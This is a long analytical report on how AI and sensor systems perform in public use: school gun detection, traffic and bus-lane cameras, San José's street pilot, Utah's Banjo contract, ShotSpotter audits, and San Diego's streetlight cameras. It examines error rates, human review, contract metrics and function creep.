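Nearby Charles County uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that fewer recipients meant less chance of miscommunication. He also said the district had had no false positives, but that probably depends on how he defines them, because he described contacting parents when the software flagged students playing with toy weapons. His arrangement would have prevented the particular mistake at Kenwood, but a principal may learn of a real gun later under it.

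The inspector general concluded that the software had shown no bias because it detects objects and doesn't take a person's race or gender into account. That doesn't rule out bias. The British tests found that face recognition software made more false matches for Black people at low thresholds, even though it isn't given anyone's race. A gun detector could similarly make more errors when a dark object is in a dark-skinned hand. Only a comparison of error rates across groups would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which can't be determined by testing the software.

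### Evidence that the software finds guns

There is little evidence of successful detections. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) cites a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. This suggests that such systems can find real guns in schools, and finding even one could matter a great deal. But the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many guns the system missed and how many false alerts it raised.

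Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman, had demanded a review. County school and police officials showed him examples of alerts that they said had helped prevent bad outcomes. Their joint statement gives no details of these cases. The district could describe them without naming students, and say whether staff would have noticed the object without the alert.

The software costs the district $2.6 million over three years, or about $90 a year for each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted. At that price, preventing one shooting would easily justify the purchase, even if nearly all the alerts were useless, as long as false alerts did little harm. But Antioch casts doubt on whether the software gives enough warning to prevent a shooting, and the harm from false alerts was not small at Kenwood.

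### Reviews and lawsuits since Kenwood

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and retrained administrators and police in November 2025. That month the software caused another false alarm in the county, at Parkville High School, according to Hoodline (2025).

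Schools in neighboring Baltimore City use Evolv's scanners, and the city council held a hearing on both companies' systems in January 2026. The Kansas City Defender reports that both companies have a designation under the SAFETY Act, a federal law that limits the liability of companies selling antiterrorism technology.

Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. Omnilert apologized to the students and their families, but said the cancellation within about two minutes showed why human review matters. The police had earlier said the officers responded appropriately to the information they had.

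The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using Gun Detect or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers also recommend that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. These two changes would address the failure at Kenwood more directly than annual training, because they don't depend on a principal noticing a text message. The district's contract with Omnilert ends in 2027.

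## Traffic and street-condition cameras in Queensland, New York and San José

Detecting traffic violations is a much easier task than detecting guns. Violations such as holding a phone while driving or blocking a bus lane are common, and a photo usually shows whether one happened. Nobody has to respond within seconds, because the penalty comes in the mail.

In Queensland, Australia, AI flagged 2.7 million possible phone and seat-belt offenses in 2024, and human reviewers rejected all but 114,000. New York's bus cameras led to about 3,800 wrong tickets that year, although the software seems to have recognized the vehicles correctly. San José's pilot detected 97% of potholes but was only 12.5% accurate at detecting vehicles that people live in.

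### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

Queensland's Department of Transport and Main Roads has used AI cameras to catch drivers using phones and people without seat belts since July 2021. The cameras come from Acusensus, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The state sent only warning letters for the first three months and began issuing fines that November.

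The state also changed the law when it introduced the cameras. The old offense was using a hand-held phone, but a photo can't easily show whether a phone is in use. Under the new rule, described in the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), drivers may not have a phone in their hand or resting on any part of their body, even if it is switched off. Reviewers can check this from a photo, but the rule also applies to drivers who weren't using their phones.

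The law requires a person to judge each case before the state issues a fine. An employee of the supplier checks every photo the AI flags, which the system has cropped to protect people's privacy. Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office then review the cases the supplier forwards. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024:

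| Stage | Cases received | Cases passed on | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Supplier's reviewers | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 95% |
| Revenue office | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | 17% |

The 208.4 million are assessments, not vehicles, because the AI can assess the same photo for both a phone and a seat belt. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew.

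Only about 4% of the AI's flags led to a fine. About 1.2% of all assessments produced a flag that did not lead to a fine, which is thousands of times the Met's rate of false alerts per face. Queensland can tolerate this because a reviewer can reject a photo without stopping anyone on the street. Reviewing 2.7 million photos a year at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, or about four full-time jobs.

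Queensland also protects drivers by having reviewers decide on each photo before the driver is contacted, so a rejected photo does the driver no harm. At Kenwood High School, by contrast, police received the alert before school staff had reviewed it.

A second reviewer at the revenue office helps more if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose the 23,000 cases they rejected were all harmless, each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of harmless photos, and a fine requires both to agree. The office would then issue about 230 wrong fines if the reviewers' mistakes were independent, but about 2,600 if the same photos fooled both of them, perhaps because a wallet looks like a phone.

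None of these figures measures how many offenses the AI missed. The camera systems quickly delete images once the AI or a reviewer has ruled out an offense, which protects privacy but makes misses harder to find later. An audit official told MPs in the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025) that the department checks the AI's results against human judgments every week and uses the findings to improve the model. If the checks include photos that the AI ruled out, the department could use them to estimate recall, but the auditor's report gives no estimate. A miss matters less here than in a school, since a driver who often holds a phone will probably pass a camera again.

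### Correct photos and wrong penalties

Despite careful review of the photos, 1,842 drivers received too many demerit points, which can lead to the loss of a license. Queensland doubles the points for repeat seat-belt offenses within 12 months, but if the unbelted person is a passenger, the driver gets double points only if the passenger is under 16. Police at the roadside could find out the passenger's age, but the camera system doubled the points without that information.

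The fault lasted from November 2021 to August 2023. According to the Queensland Government's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023), 505 of the drivers had already served a suspension they should not have received, and another 121 were serving one. The offenses and fines were correct. In *Camera Detected Offence Program*, the transport minister, Bailey (2023), called the problem a design fault and told Parliament that an outside firm would review the program.

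Adding more photo reviewers would not have helped, because the existing reviewers were right that the passenger wasn't wearing a seat belt properly. The department found the fault by analyzing offenses for which the system had already issued penalties.

Medical exemptions caused a similar problem. James Lister, who chaired the parliamentary committee, said some of his constituents had kept a doctor's letter in the car for years, and police who stopped them had accepted it. The cameras had no way to check for a letter, so after they arrived these drivers were fined and learned that they needed a new form.

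The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Impact Analysis Statement* (2026) lists further changes the government proposed in June 2026. The amendments would allow passenger nominations for seat-belt offenses caught on camera. They would also remove demerit points for passenger-related seat-belt offenses, so the passenger's age would no longer affect the driver's points. The fine for a phone or seat-belt offense is now about A$1,295, so mistakes would still be expensive.

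### What the Queensland auditor found missing

The auditor found that the camera program had an oversight board, clear responsibilities and quarterly meetings with the supplier. But the department had not done a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras, which a government policy had required for a year. Its earlier assessments had mostly covered privacy. It also had not checked whether the program's oversight met the new policy, and it had no central record of where it used AI.

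The audit examined how the department manages risk and gives no error rate for the fines, so these gaps don't show that any fines were wrong. A broader assessment might have revealed the problems with passengers' ages and doctors' letters before they affected drivers, if it had covered what police officers at the roadside knew that a camera would not capture. The department agreed to the auditor's recommendations.

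### New York's tickets for legally parked cars

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) mounts cameras inside the windshields of its buses to catch vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops. Software from the supplier, Hayden AI, finds vehicles ahead of the bus and determines whether they have stopped somewhere they shouldn't. The system therefore has to recognize a vehicle, read its plate, locate it, and apply the rules for that place and time.

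In 2024, cameras on two bus routes, the M79 in Manhattan and the Bx35 in the Bronx, led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reports that over 870 went to legally parked vehicles. Roughly 3,000 others went to drivers who should have received only a warning, because the routes were still in their warning period.

The evidence suggests that the errors came from the rules and map loaded into the system. Legal parking zones interrupt the M79's bus lane, and nobody had programmed the system to exclude them. The system also had the wrong timing for the warning period. The MTA blamed both "mapping of curb areas" and the timing of the warnings. Neither the MTA nor Hayden AI reported that the software had mistaken another object for a car, misread plates or mismeasured a bus's position.

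Hayden AI's Charley Territo called the error "a configuration issue" that had nothing to do with the AI (Rose, 2025, *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*). That describes the cause fairly, but it doesn't excuse the product, because a monitor that recognizes cars perfectly is still unreliable if its map is wrong. Checking the photos could also have revealed the error. Johnatan Cuji, one of the drivers, pointed out that the photo on his ticket showed his car parked before the bus lane began.

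City employees are supposed to review every violation before the city issues a ticket, and they should have been able to reject a photo like Cuji's. The city's Department of Transportation would not say why they missed hundreds of such cases or how many reviewers it had. The city's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras together produced more than 40,000 violations a day. Spending 30 seconds on each would take about 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

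The tickets from the warning period were harder to catch by looking at photos. The photos could show a car that was blocking a bus lane, so a reviewer would also have needed to know when fines began on that route. Software could check every ticket against that date.

The MTA's current rules, set out on its *Automated Camera Enforcement* page, also require two buses to observe a vehicle before the city issues a violation. This helps to distinguish a parked car from one that stopped briefly. It would not have prevented the errors on the M79, because both buses would presumably have used the same wrong map.

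Reviewers also need to recognize correct detections that don't deserve a fine. reports.jehiah.cz's *MTA Rejected Bus Camera Violations* lists exemptions for emergency vehicles, buses and commercial vehicles that stop for less than 20 minutes. The MTA rejects other cases because the plate has no matching record, something blocks the view or the lens is dirty. It publishes data on issued and rejected violations, so outsiders can study which cases reviewers throw out.

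Drivers could not rely on appeals to correct wrong tickets. George Han, a Manhattan dermatologist, received more than ten wrong tickets, including three in one day. He tried to contest them with little success and received apologies only after a local television station reported his case.

The MTA said it had voided the wrong tickets and refunded payments, and that the faults in the map and warning dates had been fixed. Neither the MTA nor the city announced a change to the human review. The MTA normally uses the 60-day warning period to find such mistakes before fines begin, but here the system issued fines during that period. The wrong tickets equal about 0.7% of the more than 530,000 violations issued since 2019, but all the known errors were on two newly activated routes, so the known error rate there was higher than the average.

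The program had grown to 76 routes by October 2026, some of them still in the warning period. The MTA told Rose that buses on routes with cameras were 5% faster and had 20% fewer collisions. On its own page, it credits the cameras together with bus lanes and street upgrades, so the cameras may not explain all of the improvement. Streetsblog NYC's *Go ACE! Bus Stops Are Clearer Than Ever* (2026) reports that the number of drivers caught blocking bus stops fell 40% on 50 routes after the cameras started. This suggests that drivers changed their behavior, although the number would also fall if the cameras missed more violations.

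### Potholes and lived-in vehicles in San José

San José, California, used cameras on city vehicles to look for problems that residents would otherwise have to report. In the first phase, from December 2023 to July 2024, the city tested software from four suppliers, mostly on footage from one council district. It used GoPro cameras on a parking enforcement vehicle, according to Government Technology's *San Jose to Expand AI-Powered Road Safety Pilot*.

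City staff reviewed the test footage themselves and compared it with the AI's detections instead of relying on the suppliers' figures. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes the results:

| Target | Published result |
|---|---|
| Potholes | 97% true positive rate |
| Trash and debris | 88% accuracy |
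| Recreational vehicles (RVs) | 70% accuracy |
| Lived-in vehicles | 12.5% accuracy |
| Vehicles parked for over 72 hours | Unreliable |

The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) reported results for potholes and trash. It listed lived-in vehicles among the system's targets but gave no accuracy figure for them.

The percentages may not all measure the same thing. True positive rate is another name for recall, but "accuracy" could mean recall, precision or the share of all decisions that were correct. The summary gives no false-alert rates or sample sizes. A result of 12.5% is exactly one in eight, so it may be based on very few vehicles.

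Even so, the large gap between potholes and lived-in vehicles makes sense. A pothole's shape is visible in the picture, and if two reviewers disagree about one, someone can go and look at it. Whether a person lives in a car depends on where that person sleeps, which a passing camera usually can't see.

Sumability's *San Jose Uses AI to Detect Homeless Encampments, Raising Privacy Concerns* says the software has to infer whether someone lives in a vehicle from indirect signs, such as litter, clothing and appliances outside it. A family on a camping trip may leave the same things outside, while someone living in a tidy sedan may leave nothing. If two cars look the same and someone lives in only one of them, the software cannot tell them apart, however many pictures it is trained on. People labeling the pictures have the same problem, so a high score might only mean that the software matches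 their guesses.

Lived-in vehicles are probably rare among parked cars, which would lower precision further. Suppose people live in one of every 200 parked cars, and the software flags 90% of those and 3% of the others. Only about 13% of its flags would be correct. If the city's 12.5% is a precision figure, the low base rate could explain much of it.

The city also tried to find vehicles parked in one place for more than 72 hours. Detecting a vehicle is easy, but identifying this offense requires recognizing the same vehicle three days later. The model lost track of vehicles that had moved slightly. The city blurred license plates to protect privacy, which presumably made recognizing vehicles harder. New York's cameras read plates, so they can match a vehicle recorded from two buses.

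Some errors also do more harm than others. A false pothole report might waste a crew's trip, but reporting a homeless person's belongings as trash could lead a crew to throw them away. The summary mentions concerns that the trash detector could misidentify encampments. The city dropped encampment and graffiti detection from the pilot because of limited capacity and privacy concerns.

As of September 2025, San José's pilot had not yet changed how the city handles hazards (Thorpe, 2025, *San José reports 97 percent pothole detection in AI pilot*). In a second phase, with a $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation, the city added street sweepers and began looking for more problems in bike lanes and on sidewalks.

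According to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*, the system in that phase flagged nearly 70% of issues before residents reported them, and found 50% more non-pothole hazards than residents did. Early detection could help road crews, since a small pothole is easier to repair than a large one. But the results don't include the share of flags that were wrong.

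When the city released these results, it had not yet fully connected the system to 311, its service that receives about 300,000 reports a year from residents. Stephen Caines, the city's chief innovation officer, hopes that residents will eventually need to report fewer problems. For now, their reports are also a useful check on recall, because the city can count how many of the reported potholes the cameras missed on the streets they filmed.

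## Procurement audits of Banjo and of gunshot sensors

San José's staff tested software from four suppliers before the city expanded its pilot. Utah's attorney general skipped that step in 2019, when his office awarded a $20.7 million contract to Banjo, a Utah company that promised to detect crimes and emergencies in real time. The state auditor later reported that the product lacked the artificial intelligence Banjo had advertised.

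A benchmark could not have revealed this, because it only scores submitted software. A procurement auditor can use the supplier's bid, the contract and the records of use to find out whether the product exists as described, how the contract defines success, and whether the buyer ever checked. In Utah, nobody had checked Banjo's product before the state bought it. New York's police checked their gunshot sensors every month, but with a formula that left out false alerts.

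### How Banjo got access to emergency data

Banjo said its product, Live Time, could combine government data with social media and private security feeds to detect child abductions, active shooters and traffic accidents. The contract promised AI that could analyze "thousands of live data sources" at once, according to Deseret News.

The attorney general's office first hired Banjo without competition, under a contract that took effect in November 2018. It then invited bids and awarded the larger contract in June 2019. Officials from the office and three state departments judged the bids on what the companies claimed. The auditor noted that other bidders might have been able to supply what Live Time actually did, but the officials were comparing those bidders with capabilities Live Time didn't appear to have. FOX 13 reports that lawmakers learned the scale of the work at a committee hearing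 in 2019.

The state contract also helped Banjo get local data. The attorney general's office recommended that public safety agencies cooperate, and 911 dispatch centers signed their own data-sharing agreements. Banjo's employees then set up queries that ran directly on the centers' databases, over an encrypted connection whose keys Banjo controlled. In theory, Banjo could have changed a query without the center knowing. The auditor said each center should have built an interface that released only the permitted data.

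Banjo's most striking evidence was a mock kidnapping. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2021), the company told the state that police took eight hours to find the child and that its Live Time software took eight minutes. The attorney general's office accepted this claim without checking it. Even if the times were right, a skilled operator with a good dashboard might have been as fast without any AI. A fair test would have staged several cases and compared Live Time with an analyst who had the same data but not the software.

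### How the auditor found no AI

The review began after news broke in spring 2020 that Banjo's founder, Damien Patton, had years earlier identified with white supremacist groups. The attorney general's office suspended Banjo's contract and asked the state auditor, John Dougall, to look into privacy and bias. Dougall told The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) that his office had never audited an algorithm for bias, and he formed a commission that included outside experts.

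On June 12, 2020, Banjo demonstrated Live Time to the commission, which compared the demonstration with a redacted copy of the company's bid. The Utah Office of the State Auditor's *Limited Review of Banjo* (2021) describes the product as a dashboard of data from Utah government sources, such as dispatch centers, police agencies and traffic cameras. Banjo had an agreement to gather Twitter data, but the commission saw no evidence of Twitter data in the product. The company told the commission that it did not use techniques that met the industry's definition of AI. The bias review therefore had no algorithm to assess, as VentureBeat put it.

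The commission learned this from a demonstration and the company's answers. The attorney general's office could have asked for both before awarding the contract.

The auditor couldn't watch Live Time work because it no longer held any Utah data. In his reply, Attorney General Sean Reyes said Banjo was still building and testing the system when the state suspended the contract, and that more data sources were due to come online. That may explain some of the missing features, but Banjo had held a state contract for about a year and a half at the time of the suspension.

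Reyes also wrote that the auditor had confirmed that Banjo never received sensitive personal data. In fact, the auditor only considered such access much less likely than people had feared, because the product did so little. He thought dispatch centers had probably given Banjo access to tables with more data than it needed, possibly including sensitive personal data.

### Utah's buying principles

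In February 2021 the commission published 12 recommended principles for government bodies that buy software using sensitive data, along with a list of recommended questions for suppliers and buyers. It advised suppliers to demonstrate that their marketing claims are true, and buyers to be especially careful with claims about AI, unusual combinations of data, and real-time analysis, all of which Banjo had made.

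Under the principles, buyers should also not accept anecdotes as proof. The supplier should state measurable success criteria in its bid, and the project should include automatic reporting of the results. For an AI product, the buyer should learn where the training and test data came from and keep checking the output for bias. Other principles cover data sharing, security, consent, background checks and the supplier's finances.

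Some of the accompanying questions are more useful than the principles. They cover how well the agency's current method works, what the supplier knows about its product's false positives and false negatives, and how the agency will decide that the product isn't performing. If the British Transport Police had answered the last question before their face recognition trial, they would have known what to do after scanning 500,000 faces and making no arrests.

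The documents leave much of the testing to the supplier, though. They call for outside validation "where possible" and do not require a trial at the buyer's site. They would probably have stopped the Banjo purchase, but they would be less help with a product that does roughly what the supplier describes and scores well every month on a badly chosen measure.

### Microphones instead of cameras

ShotSpotter fits that description. It uses microphones rather than video, but auditors have studied its alerts in the field unusually well. Police go to the scene of each alert and record what they find, so auditors have thousands of outcomes to count.

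When several sensors pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from, using the time and angle at which the sound reached each one. An employee of the supplier, SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter), then listens to the recording and decides, normally within a minute, whether to alert the police. Fireworks are an obvious source of error because they sound like gunshots and carry far.

### Chicago's 50,176 alerts

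The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers every alert that police responded to from January 2020 through May 2021. Of these 50,176 alerts, 4,556 (9.1%) led to a report of a crime that probably involved a gun.

The denominator is debatable. The records give no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and excluding those raises the share to 10.9%. The Inspector General also counted alerts that dispatchers had marked as duplicates. Because 8,379 records had that mark, nearly the same number as had no outcome, the two groups may largely overlap. If they do, 10.9% is the better figure.

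The numerator may include some false alerts. It counts all 242 homicides, although some may not have involved a gun, and 239 cases of unlawful handgun possession, which officers could have discovered after a false alert. But it leaves out real shots that left no evidence. Officers closed 29,480 alerts under a catch-all code for "other police service," which doesn't indicate how carefully they searched.

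Some officers also treated frequent alerts, even unconfirmed ones, as a reason to suspect people in the area. The Inspector General read a random sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match a particular alert. In 10 of them, officers gave the frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for a stop or a search. Only one of the 10 stops led to an arrest.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that the report examined how police used ShotSpotter, not how well it worked, and relied on incomplete data. Both points are fair. The Inspector General wrote that the records might not allow a well-informed judgment of ShotSpotter's value. But Chicago had bought the system for $33 million over three years without holding its own competition, by adopting a contract that Louisville had awarded. In December 2020, eight months before the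 report, it extended the contract for two more years without records that could show whether the system was worth the money.

### New York's confirmed shootings

New York's auditors looked at fewer alerts but also examined the contract. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, started with alerts from two months. The auditors chose July 2022 because it had the lowest score under the contract that fiscal year, and September 2022 because it was the latest month available. Police had confirmed 20% and 17% of those months' alerts as shootings, so the auditors added January through June 2023, when the monthly share was between 8% and 13%. The months weren't a random sample, and the auditors say the results can't be projected to other periods.

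An alert counted as confirmed if police found evidence such as a gun, casings or video, or if there was a victim, an eyewitness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. Only the result of the first investigation counted. The auditors examined June 2023 in the most detail:

| Result | Alerts | Share | Average time at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | not given |
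| Unconfirmed, no evidence found | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |

The unconfirmed and unfounded alerts took 427 hours, or twice that if officers went in pairs.

The sensors also had benefits. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so police might not have learned of them without the sensors. Officers reached the scene of an alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, against 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about shots fired outdoors. Public data had suggested a gain of about five minutes, but those data included 911 calls about robberies and burglaries. The police department said the real gain was larger than the auditors found, because people wait before they call. That is probably true, though the sensors' alerts also took 43 seconds to reach the police.

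### How false alerts raise the score

By the contract's measure, the same system reached its 90% target in 2022 everywhere except Manhattan, and in all five boroughs from January to June 2023. The target was to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire and locate it within 25 meters, excluding silenced weapons and small calibers. The police calculated the score like this:

score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noise)

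Every alert counts as a success, whatever officers find:

| What happens | Effect on the contract score |
|---|---|
| Alert, and police find evidence of a shooting | Success |
| Alert, and police find nothing | Success |
| Alert, and police find firecrackers | Success |
| No alert, but police confirm a shooting | Error |
| No alert, and nobody reports the shot | Not counted |

False alerts therefore raise the score. In February 2022 the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 105/135, or 78%. If it had also sent 165 alerts about fireworks, the score would have been 270/300, exactly the required 90%.

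If the company missed the target in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owed the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. It owed nothing for false alerts. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the New York City Comptroller called this a significant incentive to over-report. The audit doesn't show that the company deliberately over-reported.

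The formula also counts a miss only if police confirm the shooting, but counts an alert as a success without any confirmation. In Manhattan in 2022, the system sent 1,518 alerts and failed to report 213 confirmed shootings, which gave it a score of 88%. The audit doesn't include the number of Manhattan alerts that police confirmed. If the share was between 8% and 20%, as in the citywide sample, police confirmed about 120 to 300 alerts, and recall for confirmed shootings would have been only 36% to 59%. Manhattan was the worst borough, so recall elsewhere was probably higher.

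### Whether an unconfirmed alert was a real shot

SoundThinking said the audit focused on the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reports. The main defense of the system, which the police also gave the auditors, is that an unconfirmed alert may still be a real shot. Someone can fire into the air and drive away, and a revolver doesn't eject its casings. Officers searching a dark street for half an hour could easily miss the evidence.

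In June 2023, officers confirmed 13% of the alerts as gunshots and found a harmless explanation for only 5%. The other 82% were unconfirmed, which is a good reason not to call 87% of the alerts false. Precision could be anywhere from 13%, if no unconfirmed alert was a real shot, to 95%, if all of them were.

The missing number is how often a real shot leaves evidence that officers find. If that share is e, and police never confirm a false alert by mistake, then:

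confirmed share = precision × e

Precision would be 90% if officers found evidence after only about 14% of real shots, and 26% if they found it after half. New York could estimate this rate from shootings recorded by street cameras, by counting how often officers found other evidence before anyone checked the video. It could also search the locations of a few hundred randomly chosen alerts again in daylight.

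Police could also test the system by firing live rounds into bullet traps and setting off fireworks at recorded times, without telling the company's reviewers. This would measure recall and show how often reviewers mistake fireworks for shots. It wouldn't measure precision on the street, which also depends on how common fireworks and gunshots are there.

A 2016 Brookings Institution study, cited by Chicago's Inspector General, found that residents of Washington, DC, called 911 about only 12.4% of incidents of gunfire. This figure supports the company less than it seems to, because the study used ShotSpotter's data, and many false alerts would also produce a low rate of calls. In New York, people called 911 about 73% of the confirmed shootings in June 2023. That share probably overstates the rate for gunfire in general, because a call can itself confirm an alert.

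Even accurate alerts may not reduce crime. The Inspector General also cites a 2020 study of St. Louis, where police responses to reported gunshots rose 80% after the city installed sensors. The study found no significant fall in crime attributable to the sensors. A 2021 study of 68 large metropolitan counties found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests, but the study could have missed a local effect because sensors often cover only part of a county.

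### What the cities did next

The Comptroller's audit recommended that New York's police not renew the contract in December 2024 without a more thorough evaluation. The police disagreed, saying there was no time for one and that losing the system could endanger the public. In February 2025 Comptroller Brad Lander refused to register the renewal because it included an extra one-year option that city rules did not allow, and because the police had not obtained the required legal approvals for the changed terms. His office can only review procedure, and the audit played no part in the decision.

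The company called the problem an easily reconcilable technicality. Less than two weeks after the refusal, SoundThinking (2025) announced a multi-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. NYPD's *ShotSpotter Impact & Use Policy* (2026), updated in February, still describes the system as in use. New York provided 29% of the company's revenue in 2025, according to Kurrant's *Detroit City Council Extends ShotSpotter Contract Amid Cost and Privacy Debate*. Buchanan's *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (2026) reports that Phoenix renewed its $6 million gunshot-detection contract in December 2026, despite little data showing that the technology is effective.

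Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, after spending roughly $53 million on it since 2018. Homicides fell about 29% across the city in 2025, and about 32% in the 12 neighborhoods where the sensors had been, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Homicides can therefore fall sharply without the sensors, but the figures don't show that the sensors had no effect, because many other things influence homicides.

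Chicago may soon have gunshot detection again. In October 2026 the city was considering bids from nine companies, including SoundThinking, and planned a pilot in six police districts to "independently evaluate vendors' claims." Voters overwhelmingly backed the technology's return in a November referendum, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The city has since changed its plan for the pilot. On November 18 the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Lum (2026), *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

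If six districts produced half as many alerts as twelve used to, the city would get about 1,500 a month. That is enough to estimate the share that police can confirm, but the city would also have to stage gunfire to measure recall.

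## San Diego's streetlight cameras: from traffic counts to police evidence

San Diego bought streetlight sensors to save energy and count traffic, whereas New York and Chicago bought gunshot sensors for their police. San Diego's police still became the main users of the streetlight sensors. Detectives obtained streetlight video 322 times between August 2018 and May 2020, while the city's planners never got the traffic data they wanted. The mayor ordered the sensors switched off in September 2020. The city then passed a surveillance law and bought new cameras with license-plate readers, which the City Council voted to drop in November 2026.

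### What the council approved

The San Diego City Council unanimously approved a contract with GE Current, a General Electric subsidiary, on December 13, 2016. According to the San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020), the contract provided for LED lamps in about 8,600 streetlights and sensors on about 4,200. In *"Smart Streetlights" to be Deployed in San Diego*, the city promised a 60% cut in energy costs, directions to open parking spaces, and data on which intersections to improve. Officials expected the project to pay for itself over 13 years, according to Government Technology's *San Diego to Cover Half the City with Intelligent Streetlights*.

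Each sensor unit had cameras and microphones and covered an oval of about 36 by 54 meters, according to IEEE Spectrum's *San Diego Installs Smart Streetlights to Monitor the Metropolis*. Every five minutes the unit turned its recordings into anonymous code and sent it to the cloud, where the city kept it indefinitely. The code might show that a vehicle of a certain size had passed at a certain speed, but not that it was a red Subaru. The video stayed on the unit for five days, until new video overwrote it.

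Council members could have learned about the video from the contract, which listed a service for retrieving "photos and video" from public roads. The ordinance they passed also named public safety as a possible use. But city staff emphasized the lighting and called the cameras and microphones "sensor nodes," according to La Prensa San Diego's *SD Adds 3,200 Surveillance Cameras Within New Street Light Program*. Tech Policy Press' *San Diego Street Smarts and Surveillance* reports that the project director told the press the cameras were not capturing video at the time.

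The City of San Diego (2018) said in a May 2018 fact sheet that the system would collect no personally identifiable information. This was true of the anonymous code but not of the video, which police began using three months later.

### Parking data that didn't show free spaces

The sensors were first meant to help drivers find parking, but by spring 2020 they still couldn't, according to Voice of San Diego, a local news site. The data showed how many cars entered and left an area, but not which spaces were free. Only about a dozen of the more than 3,000 sensors produced pedestrian counts, and officials knew of no public app that used the data. Still, a developer or researcher asked for access about once a week, and the city's sustainability department used the data to study how stay-at-home orders affected pedestrian activity.

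City staff hoped to fix these problems by adding pedestrian sensors every week. But in August 2022 the Office of the Independent Budget Analyst's *Proposed Response to Grand Jury Report "Smart Streetlights"* reported that the department in charge had judged that the system could not give it useful data for planning.

The Port of San Diego, a separate agency, learned this for far less money. It spent about $109,000 on 23 of the same sensors and data services, and took the sensors down at the end of 2019 after a year and a half. Port staff told Voice of San Diego that they could get equal or better traffic data by sending people to watch the road or by using sensors already in the pavement. The city would probably have found the problem before ordering thousands of sensors if it had made the same comparison in its downtown pilot.

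The budget analyst's figures show what the city spent:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loan from General Electric, amount drawn | $19.9 million |
| Part of the loan spent on buying sensors and initially running them | $11.8 million |
| Another 1,000 sensors, still in storage in 2022 | $2.9 million |
| Annual loan payments | $1.65 million |
| Annual energy savings | $475,000 |
| Estimated annual cost of running the sensors (2020) | $2.4 million |

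The energy savings covered only 29% of the loan payments. In 2016 the mayor's office promised savings of $2.8 million a year, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Memo Reveals Huge Cost Overruns For San Diego's 'Smart Streetlights'*. The city installed fewer lights than planned, which explains part of the gap. But a city official, Erik Caldwell, also found that staff had overestimated the savings by about $800,000 a year (Hargrove, Payton and Jones, 2020). He blamed a lack of oversight and staff with "limited technological expertise."

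### How detectives found the cameras

In summer 2018, investigators were looking for video of a killing downtown when they noticed a camera in a streetlamp, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego police ramp up use of streetlamp cameras to crack cases* (2019). The police requested the footage that August, and soon asked for more:

| Period ending | Total uses since August 2018 |
|---|---|
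| March 2019 | 46 |
| June 2019 | 99 |
| August 2019 | over 140 |
| January 2020 | 246 |
| May 2020 | 322 |

The average rose from about 6 uses a month in the first eight months to about 20 a month after that.

The department issued its own rules in March 2019, seven months after it first used the cameras. Officers could request video only after a crime, and only authorized staff could retrieve it. The rules also banned face recognition and license-plate readers to protect privacy. The department could change these rules without asking the council.

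Police leaders said they used the footage only in the most serious cases, such as homicide and rape, according to Police1. The City Attorney's list includes less serious ones:

| Type of case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Fatal or serious collisions and felony hit-and-runs | 79 |
| Homicide or attempted homicide | 44 |
| Robbery or burglary | 36 |
| Felony assault with a weapon | 33 |
| Sexual assault | 13 |
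| Vandalism | 11 |
| Other, including one case of illegal dumping | 30 |

The City Attorney says the streetlights "assisted" the police in these cases. But the cases add up to 246, the number in which police had sought footage, so the list must include requests that produced nothing useful.

### How function creep works

Function creep can happen without anyone planning it or deceiving anyone. San Diego's sensors could do far more than the task the council had in mind. A traffic engineer needs only a count from each street, but the sensors produced it by filming everyone who passed.

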